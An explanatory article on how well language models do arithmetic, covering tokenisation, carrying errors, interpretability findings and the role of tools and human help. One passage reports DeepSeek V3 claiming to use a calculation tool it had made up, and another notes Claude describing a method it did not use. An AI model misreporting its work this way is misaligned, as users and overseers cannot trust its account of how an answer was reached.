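# How Reliably AI Systems Do Arithmetic and Mathematics, and How Much Tools and Human Help Contribute

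## What happens when an AI is asked to calculate

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and they answer questions the same way, one piece at a time. They have no built-in multiplication routine, so any arithmetic they can do comes from that training. Some systems built around these models are now very good at mathematics. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, AI began solving some of the hardest open problems in the summer of 2026, and in September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

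Language models can also get a long sum wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers of equal length, from one digit to a hundred, and to write just the answer. Every model that didn't run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and at twenty digits most of them made some mistakes. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. Still, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) calls language models "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic" in the same sentence that credits them with the Navier–Stokes proof.

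People must learn to add before they can do research mathematics. The way a language model produces numbers helps explain why this order doesn't always hold for machines.

### Why the first digit comes first

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In numbers, a token may hold one digit or up to three, depending on the model. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so it reads 47323 as 473 followed by 23. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output, called a forward pass, and gives every possible next token a probability. Ordinary software then picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A hard token gets about as much computation as an easy one.

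Language models write numbers from left to right, but people usually add on paper from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) illustrates the problem with 147 + 255. A person adds the units first (7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1), then the tens (4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1), then the hundreds (1 + 2 + 1 = 4), and gets 402. A model with one-digit tokens has to write the 4 first. Because the tens digits add up to 9, whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on whether the units column produces a carry. The small models tested in the paper often made mistakes in cases like this.

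### One product in five arrangements

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, uses 47,323 × 19,223, which equals 909,690,029, as his example of a question with exactly one right answer. An AI product can arrive at that answer in quite different ways.

Suppose the user demands the answer at once, with no working. A model with three-digit tokens then writes 909, 690 and 029 in three forward passes. The first token is already hard to get right, because the leading tokens of the two numbers, 473 and 192, multiply to 90,816, which suggests 908. Getting 909 requires the trailing digits too. The last two digits are easy, because 23 × 23 is 529 and the product must therefore end in 29. The middle digits are the hardest. The ten-thousands digit needs five small products (3×1, 2×9, 3×2, 7×2 and 4×3, which total 53) plus a 6 carried from the columns to the right. That makes 59, so the digit is 9 and 5 carries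 to the next column. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on four-digit products in the ordinary way. The networks soon learned the outermost digits but never learned the middle ones.

A wrong answer of this sort tends to look right. A blog post from the early months of ChatGPT, *Why can't little chatty do math* (2023), describes a large product that had the correct number of digits and the correct first and last couple of digits, but an error in between. Bolton and colleagues measured the same tendency in a small 2026 model, whose wrong products were off by 1.1% on average. The network does all the arithmetic itself in these cases, whether the answer is right or wrong.

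Now let the model write out its work before answering:

```
47,323 ×      3 =     141,969
47,323 ×     20 =     946,460
47,323 ×    200 =   9,464,600
47,323 ×  9,000 = 425,907,000
47,323 × 10,000 = 473,230,000
          total = 909,690,029
```

When a model writes out its working, the network still does all the arithmetic, but the text serves as its memory because later passes read each finished line. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that each step of school long multiplication involves only two digits and a carry. Writing makes the steps smaller, but the model can still get one wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Qwen3-8B, multiplying 62 by 79, got both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Writing is also slow. Companies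 now train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, and *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation.

With access to Python, the model can write one line of code, `print(47323 * 19223)`, and stop. This is a tool call. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model that splits tasks, repeats attempts, runs tools and selects or checks answers, passes the line to the Python interpreter and returns the output to the model as text. Python does all the arithmetic. The network turns the question into the right expression and copies the nine-digit result into its reply, and it can get either step wrong. Bie and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution still made a few errors in addition,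 either because the model skipped the tool or because it miscopied the tool's result. A model's claim that it used a tool also doesn't prove that it did. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplication by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), found that DeepSeek V3 cited a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

In a vote, the scaffold puts the same question to the network 25 times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens that the attempts differ, and returns the most frequent answer. If ten attempts give the correct product, 909,690,029, and the other fifteen are spread over a dozen wrong ones, the vote returns the right answer even though most attempts were wrong. But if twelve of those fifteen make the same carrying error and give 909,590,029, that number wins, and the agreement makes it look trustworthy. The network does all the multiplying, and the scaffold only counts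 matching strings of text, as it would if the question were about the capital of France.

Finally, a person may help the model. Suppose the model writes out its lines but swaps two digits in the fourth, giving 425,097,000 and a total of 908,880,029. If the person types in the correct line, the person (or the person's calculator) did that piece of the arithmetic and the network did the rest. If the person writes only "check the fourth line", the network does all the arithmetic, but the person has found the mistake. Even "are you sure?" carries information if the person asks only after wrong answers. Human input includes all of these, as well as choosing the problem, supplying ideas, steering, selecting, checking and rewriting. It also matters well beyond arithmetic. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's researchers carried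 key ideas from one team of AI agents to another in the Navier–Stokes work.

### The network, the system and the shown case

All five routes can produce the same nine-digit answer. Much of the confusion about AI and mathematics comes from treating such an answer as evidence about three things at once: what the network can do alone, what the whole system can do, and what happened in that particular case.

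An AI system can perform much better than the network inside it. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the model Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects. With tools it scored 38.6%, and a version that ran several AI agents scored 44.4%. The last score is more relevant to someone choosing a product, and the first to someone studying what the network has learned.

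Outsiders often cannot test the network alone, because companies control what runs behind a commercial model. Kreitner and colleagues told the models they tested not to use calculators and saw no sign of calculator use in the visible reasoning. They still could not rule out hidden tools, so they ask readers to treat the results for closed models as an upper bound on what the networks can do without tools.

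A demonstration shows only that a model produced a particular answer on a particular occasion, with whatever help it had. In June 2026, sanand0 reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each scored 35 out of 35 on seven multiplication problems, each asked five times. The largest problem multiplied two nine-digit numbers. These results are impressive and a clear advance on the same test a year earlier. However, the scores do not show whether the models did the multiplication themselves or used a calculator, and seven problems are a small sample. The answer key can also be wrong. In the 2025 run, JavaScript had rounded the expected answer to the largest problem, so a model that got it exactly right could have been marked wrong.

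Accuracy is the share of questions a system gets right, while reliability means getting them right every time, on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same task. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested how large numbers could get before a model made a mistake. Told to answer with only the number, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Two older open models, the 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, were both 98.6% accurate on products up to 99 × 99, but the smaller one made its first mistake when the numbers reached 34 and the larger at 43. Rewording the request moved the smaller model's first mistake to 47, which suggests that 98.6% doesn't describe a fixed ability.

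### Does an ability that needs a calculator count?

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, wrote his essay in reply to someone who had assured him online that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can multiply. The evidence was a paper about MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85.16% of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT. Marcus objected that a pocket calculator gets 100% and that multiplication gives "no partial credit for coming close". He was more struck that MathGLM got steadily worse as the numbers got longer. Someone who knows the rule for multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, so Marcus took the decline as a sign that the network was relying on similarity to its training examples and had never learned the rule. On this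 view, giving the network a calculator corrects its answers but doesn't improve its understanding.

Declining accuracy on larger numbers is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule for multiplication. A person who knows long multiplication would also make more mistakes in their head as the numbers grew. The errors Sato reported suggest that something similar happens in larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 2 to 1 × 1, which looks like a failure to understand the question. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986, with the last digit right and the total off by 20, much as if it had followed the method but made a mistake in carrying. Marcus also wrote that a language model "never" works out such an algorithm. Bai and colleagues have since trained a tiny two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers with perfect accuracy and no written steps, though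 this took a special training method, and a perfect score at one fixed length doesn't show that the network learned a general rule. Marcus's point about reliability holds up better, because a method that fails unpredictably is a poor substitute for a calculator, however it works internally.

Others see no reason to test AI systems without a calculator. Accountants aren't considered bad at their jobs for using spreadsheets, and engineers can use calculators in their professional exams. A forum post, *Do LLMs dream of emergent sheep*, compares a language model with a mathematics plugin to a person with a calculator, because the tool helps both, but only while they have it. If people use the model and its tools together, the two should be judged together, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models already use tools for many larger calculations.

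The comparison assumes that the model uses the calculator when it should. Sato observes that a model with a calculator may still work out a small product itself during a longer task and get it wrong, so a weakness of the network can reappear in the system. Kreitner and colleagues call tools and long reasoning "crutches" because each call takes time and a network that outsources every calculation cannot use the intermediate numbers in its own internal processing.

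The two camps disagree less about engineering than they seem to. Marcus wrote in 2023 that "some kind of hybrid may well work", and he has since argued, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, for systems that combine neural networks with rule-following programs and choose the right tools for each job. Among those who resist hybrids is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who expects general learning methods to win out. He said in an article carried by Scientific American that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". Test scores can't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether "the AI can multiply" is a claim about the network alone or also about everything attached to it.

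## How a network adds and multiplies without writing anything down

Without a calculator, a Python interpreter or written working, a network has to produce each piece of the answer in a single forward pass. Within a pass, the network turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token and revises them in 28 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, so that the 59 in "36 + 59 =" can influence what the network writes after the equals sign. Each layer also has units called neurons, which transform the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the list at the equals sign determines the probability of every possible next token.

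The method a network learns for adding during training is stored somewhere among its billions of parameters. Researchers have to work it out afterwards by recording the network's activations while it does sums and changing them to see whether the answer changes.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J stores a number both as an amount, which is larger for 80 than for 30, and as a set of repeating waves. They recorded its activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into such waves. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A wave that repeated every 100 was also large, and they included it partly because people write numbers in base ten.

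These periodic features, also called Fourier features, work like dials. On the dial that comes round every 10 numbers, 36 shares a position with 46 and 56. On the dial that comes round every 2, it shares a position with all the even numbers. Because the plain amount keeps growing while the dials turn, the numbers trace out a helix, like the thread of a corkscrew:

```
helix(a) = a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)     for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
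```

That makes nine terms, one for the amount and two for each dial.

Adding 36 and 59 on the 10-dial means starting at 6 and turning nine places, which lands on 5. On the 100-dial the sum lands on 95, but neighbouring numbers there are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight inaccuracy gives 94 or 96. Neighbours on the 10-dial are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is much less likely to be wrong. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every dial, and only the plain amount distinguishes them. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm and suspect models use it because the amount alone is too imprecise.

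A helix that fits the activations might still play no part in the calculation. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with one rebuilt from only the helix's nine terms for the right number. At the layer where this worked best, the rebuilt activation moved the output towards the right answer 86% as strongly as the real activation did. A polynomial curve with a similar number of terms reached 37%. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

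The crucial step in the middle is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark guess that the neurons use trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The method also doesn't guarantee accurate sums. GPT-J added two numbers below 100 correctly only 80.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that also uses a helix. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less than a generic statistical summary of the activations did, so the models probably store numbers in other ways too.

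Dials for 10 and 100 fit well with evidence that networks handle each decimal place separately. Bolton and colleagues report that Baeumel and colleagues found distinct circuits (groups of components that do one job) for units, tens and hundreds. These circuits appear even in models such as Llama 3 8B, which receives 347 as a single token rather than as three separate digits.

### Adding 36 and 59

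The best-known look inside a commercial model is Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which includes a trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku answering 36 + 59. The company's researchers broke the activations into components that respond to recognisable patterns, such as "a number ending in 9", and followed which components influenced which. They found two paths running side by side:

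```
rough path:   about 36 + about 60      →  about 92
exact path:   ends in 6 + ends in 9    →  ends in 5
combined:     near 92 and ends in 5    →  95
```

The exact path relies on a memorised fact, as a person would: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The component that holds this fact also became active when the model had to supply the year in an academic citation (1995, for volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960), so it isn't just a memory of the addition question.

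No step in this trace carries a 1. Carrying is unnecessary as long as the rough path's estimate is within five of the true sum. If the estimate were further off, say 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so the answer would have the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. Sato reported a similar-looking error from GPT-5.2, which answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, exactly 100 too low. But that was multiplication in a different model, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

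When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn the arithmetic itself with no such guide. A model's account of how it did a sum in one pass is therefore poor evidence of what the network did, because it reflects how people usually explain sums.

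By Anthropic's own account, the trace also captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. But the mixed method in the trace differs from what training on arithmetic alone tends to produce. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts the "bespoke" circuit in Claude with the clean digit-by-digit algorithms in small specialised networks.

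### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four open models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, some of them in just one of the two numbers. No single neuron is precise enough to give the answer. A neuron that favoured results ending in 8, for instance, would also favour 168 and 178. But many neurons each raise the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer.

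Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B can do most of its arithmetic with about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule, and switching off the neurons behind one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

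Nikankin's account and the Clock algorithm both come from studies of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of the difference between them is in the level of description. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum is part of a dial in Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms and a rule about the last digit in Nikankin's. The two accounts still differ on how neatly the parts fit together. Nikankin's has an advantage here because it allows for components with no periodic pattern, such as the neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several in the same network.

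Both studies used numbers small enough for the whole answer to fit in one token, so neither can show how a network handles ten-digit numbers.

### When a carry is a close call

A network writes the answer to a long sum from left to right, so it has to work out each carry before it writes the columns that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that treats each digit as a separate token, and had it write only the answer. In their test set, it got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete sums. Most wrong digits were one too high or too low, including 657 of the 705 errors at the fifth digit.

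A carry is a whole number, but Wen and colleagues propose that the network works with a continuous quantity that they call the carry potential:

```
Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …
```

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total of the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down to a whole number gives the correct carry. In the paper's example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the units digits total 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

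In their noisy quantisation model, the network estimates Φ with a small error and then rounds the estimate down. (Quantisation means turning a continuous quantity into a whole number.) If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is:

```
P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)
```

Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number and lose a carry, and the second covers estimates that reach the next whole number and add an extra one. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05 from the pattern of mistakes. With that value, the formula gives an error rate of almost zero for a potential of 0.5, about 2% for 0.9, and about 16% for 0.95.

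The sum 4,567 + 3,432 = 7,999 is an extreme case. The hundreds, tens and units columns each total 9, so the potential carried into the thousands column is:

```
9/10 + 9/100 + 9/1,000 = 0.999
```

The correct carry is 0, so the first digit is 4 + 3 = 7. But if the estimate is only 0.001 too high, it reaches 1 and the network writes 8. If the other digits are right, the answer is then 8,999. With σ at 0.05, the formula gives a 49% risk of this error.

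No one should expect a current model to fail on this sum half the time, because Wen and colleagues fitted σ to much harder sums and found a different error pattern for the first digit of an answer, which is the digit this carry affects. The example shows how an inaccuracy of a thousandth inside the network can cause an error of 1,000 in the answer. It also shows why length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The sum 4,111 + 3,222 is just as long, but its potential is 0.333, so there is clearly no carry into the thousands.

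The evidence for the model is fairly good. Errors peaked where Φ was close to a whole number and nearly vanished halfway between, and the formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate. Wen and colleagues also pushed activations along the direction that seemed to encode the carry. One sum had a potential of 1.96, which the network had wrongly treated as 2, and a push of 0.1 corrected it. Another, farther from a whole number at 2.36, went wrong only after a push of about 0.5. The estimates got worse when the network added more numbers at once, with σ rising to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even the safest potential, 0.5, gives a wrong carry almost 5% of the time.

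"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this inaccuracy. It varies from sum to sum, but Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token, so repeating a sum would give the same wrong answer each time, and averaging the answers wouldn't remove the error.

They also argue that the network often holds the right information but fails to output it. Small classifiers could read the correct digit from the final activations with 95% accuracy on a balanced set of examples. They used such readings to correct the model as it wrote, but the best version of their method fixed only 30% of the wrong digits, raising overall digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. The evidence therefore supports their claim for some errors but not all. The method's weak point was the carry, since supplying its true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it to only 90.5%.

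### Why the middle of a product is hard

The middle digits of a product depend on more single-digit multiplications than the other digits do, as in the 47,323 × 19,223 example. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends directly on four of these multiplications, and the carry into it depends on another six.

Bai and colleagues made multiplication easier by having their networks write the answer from right to left, the order in which carries are worked out. Ordinary training still failed. After training on 80,800 worked answers, a network with two layers and four attention heads per layer got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of complete products. A network with twelve layers did no better.

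The same small network reached 100% on 1,000 unseen products when Bai and colleagues changed the training. At first the training text included the working, in a form like this:

```
12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408
```

After each round of training, researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the written working, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network was carrying out the steps in its activations.

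Bai and colleagues found where the network carries out the intermediate steps. In the first layer, each attention head picks out one pair of digits, and the network stores their product in the activation of an earlier token. When the network produces a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products that belong to that column. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, and with only two, the network can't find ten pairs of digits, multiply each pair and add up the results all at once. It has to do much of the work at earlier tokens and then retrieve the results.

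A second remedy used no written working. Bai and colleagues kept the ordinary training but added an objective that required the network to make its running sum readable at each digit of the answer. The running sum is the total of that column's products plus the carry from the right. Its last digit is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. With this added objective, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy.

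### What a network could do and what training finds

The successful networks had the same two-layer architecture as the one that failed, so two layers were enough to represent four-digit multiplication. Ordinary training didn't find the right settings. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves. One plausible reason is that storing a product and retrieving it in a later part of the network help only when the network does both, so training, which works by small improvements, doesn't produce either one alone.

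A tiny transformer that stores and combines partial products shows that transformers can multiply systematically. *Faith and Fate*, an influential 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, argued that transformers solve problems like multiplication by matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of combining the steps systematically. That was a fair account of how many models behaved, but it doesn't hold for all transformers.

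*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the digits are laid out. Distant digits have to interact only because text puts them in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, with one number along each side, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The argument is persuasive as an explanation but less helpful as a remedy, because the designer of such a network has already supplied the layout and a rule to repeat at each step, while a language model gets a line of text and a fixed number of layers.

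A perfect test score does not show which rule a network has learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which an operation called "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 cannot tell from their past answers whether they were following plus or quus. In the addition experiments the paper reports, models were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The paper also examines six remedies from earlier research. Many let models handle longer numbers before accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

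Barman and colleagues take a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the model never learned the rule, since someone who knows the rule but has limited memory should get worse gradually. This is a better test than checking whether accuracy falls, but it isn't decisive. A network trained on numbers of up to ten digits may have learned the rule for each column and still have no usable way to represent the position of an eleventh digit. Barman and colleagues themselves cite work showing that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model encodes position.

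### Wrong digits that stay even or odd

If multiplication is repeated addition, close carries might explain its errors too. Bolton and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 16,991 products, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. They gave five small open models at most ten tokens for each answer, which left no room for working.

The noisy quantisation explanation failed for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, where the best-fitting curve predicted the error rate worse than a flat line would have. Bolton and colleagues point out that the carry potential behaves very differently in multiplication. It always stays below 3 when adding three numbers, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99 because the tens column contains two products of 81 plus a carry of 8. Errors in the small products also get mixed with errors in adding them up. Carrying still made problems harder,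 and accuracy was highest on products such as 40 × 22 that need no carries.

Qwen3.5-2B showed a different pattern. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits it wrote, 92.7% had the right parity, meaning they were even when the correct digit was even and odd when it was odd. Random mistakes would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. Towards the left end of long products, the pattern disappeared and most errors were off by one.

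The dials may explain these errors. Whether a digit is even or odd and its remainder after division by 5 are together enough to identify it. If a network gets the 2-dial right but the 5-dial wrong, it can turn a 6 into 0, 2, 4 or 8, but not into an odd digit such as 7. In the network that Bai and colleagues trained, the activations for the ten digits form a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. That geometry would suit such errors. But Bolton and colleagues examined only Qwen3.5-2B's answers and have not yet looked inside the model for the cause.

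The pattern may also be limited to a few models. Wrong tens digits were still correctly odd or even 69.5% of the time in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% of the time in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only at chance level in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Those two were also the least accurate, so they may have been close to guessing. The pattern doesn't track skill either, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model (60.8% against 56.4%).

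### How far this applies to frontier models

Most of these findings come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and some from networks that do nothing except arithmetic. The low scores don't carry over to larger models. Qwen3.5-2B got about two-thirds of products right when the factors had up to two digits, far below the scores of the larger Qwen2.5 models and GPT-5.2 in Sato's tests. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model with ordinary training that reached 95% on four-digit products. Their own figure of under 1% describes small networks with a modest amount of training data, not a limit on transformers in general. Commercial models may have hidden tools, so a correct long product from one doesn't show that it stores partial products the way the two-layer network does.

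The mechanisms may change with size and training too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they warn that larger models may learn other algorithms. Wen and colleagues compared a specialised addition network at two stages of training. Partway through, its activations formed a continuous path between neighbouring digits, and errors clustered around close carries. By the end, the digits had separated into more isolated groups. Further training may therefore reduce the blurring around carries, at least on a narrow task.

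How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Wen and colleagues studied models that read one digit at a time, and they only conjecture that something similar happens in models with larger tokens. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left, would read 4567 + 3432 as 456 and 7 plus 343 and 2. The last column, 7 + 2 = 9, carries a potential of 0.9 into the first group. If the model treated that as a carry, it would begin with 800 instead of 799, and the likely wrong answer would be 8,009 rather than 8,999.

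Some general lessons look safer. The frontier models that Bie and colleagues tested also make carrying errors, even if the exact curve for Qwen3-4B doesn't apply to them. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports that accuracy on products fell steeply as "arithmetic load" rose, across models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Qwen. The load is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy often approached zero above a load of 100, the score for two five-digit numbers with no zeros. The models recognised the numbers more than 99% of the time, whether these came as text, images or audio, so they weren't misreading the questions. The accuracy scores measure only whether the final answer was right, not whether a helix, a set of small rules or a string of written steps produced it.

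## Arithmetic worked out in writing

A model that writes out its working can follow the school method or look for a shortcut. In sanand0's 2025 test, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier. Either way, each step is simple, but a long calculation has many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published the test of long addition mentioned at the start. They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from one digit to a hundred, or 10,000 sums in all, and sent each sum to seven systems with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The systems were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open model Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The team also tried several other prompts,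 but none did significantly better.

The researchers marked generously, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the right number. "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would have counted as correct if the answer was 1234. Even so, accuracy on the longer sums fell well below 100% for every system except the one with code, which usually did the sum with a short Python script and made only the few errors described earlier.

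Bie and colleagues ask for no working in their prompt, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can do hidden reasoning before they reply. The paper gives no setting or limit for this reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the adding the models did in writing.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slid sideways:

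```
correct:       555,555 + 123,456 =   679,011
misaligned:  5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006
```

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum that would result from shifting one number by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

A close carry is a column that totals exactly 9 or exactly 10, including any carry from the right. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, and a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, and a model that carries by mistake begins its answer with 3. The sum 199 + 199 contains four nines but has no close carry, because its units total 18 and its tens total 19.

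| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Anthropic and Google don't publish how these two models split numbers into tokens, so Bie and colleagues inferred it from the token counts the companies report. Some models also gave answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally thousands of digits long.

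A shift garbles almost the whole answer, but a slipped carry usually changes only a few digits, so a reader is much less likely to notice it.

GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that its three-digit tokens divided them evenly. A 99-digit number fills 33 tokens, but a 100-digit number leaves one digit over in a token of its own. This leftover digit changes the place value of every earlier token. In 4567 the token 456 stands for 4,560, while in 456789 it stands for 456,000. A model that gets the length of the last token wrong could easily put a number in the wrong place.

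Bie and colleagues found the same repeating pattern in the misalignments of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in those of models that read one digit at a time. The single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, however, so long tokens aren't the root of the problem. Grouping digits may help a model keep its place, but less so when the digits don't divide evenly into groups.

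### The chance of getting every close carry right

Misalignment can ruin an answer in one go. Carrying errors build up with length, and a simple formula describes how. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, and makes no other kind of mistake. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n with probability:

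```
P(no carrying error) = (1 − p)^n
```

In a random sum, about one column in five has a close carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, ten total 9 and nine total 10 when no carry comes in. With a carry coming in, nine pairs reach 9 and ten reach 10, so 19 pairs in 100 make a close carry in either case. A 100-digit sum therefore has about 20 close carries, and if p is 1%, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

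| Error rate per close carry | 20 digits (about 4 close carries) | 100 digits (about 20) | 1,000 digits (about 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 82% |

A model that gets almost every 20-digit sum right can therefore get almost every 1,000-digit sum wrong, even if it carries just as accurately. To have the same chance of success on a sum ten times as long, it needs an error rate per digit about ten times lower.

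To test the formula, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate, then checked where the first carrying error occurred. If the errors are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly i close carries correct before its first mistake is p(1 − p)^i. The prediction was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but it failed at the right-hand end of the sum, where several models were less likely to get the last close carry wrong than earlier ones.

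Close carries probably don't all have the same p either. If larger models work out carries from a noisy carry potential, as Wen and colleagues propose for a small model, a 9 followed by more nines is more likely to cause an error than a 9 followed by small digits.

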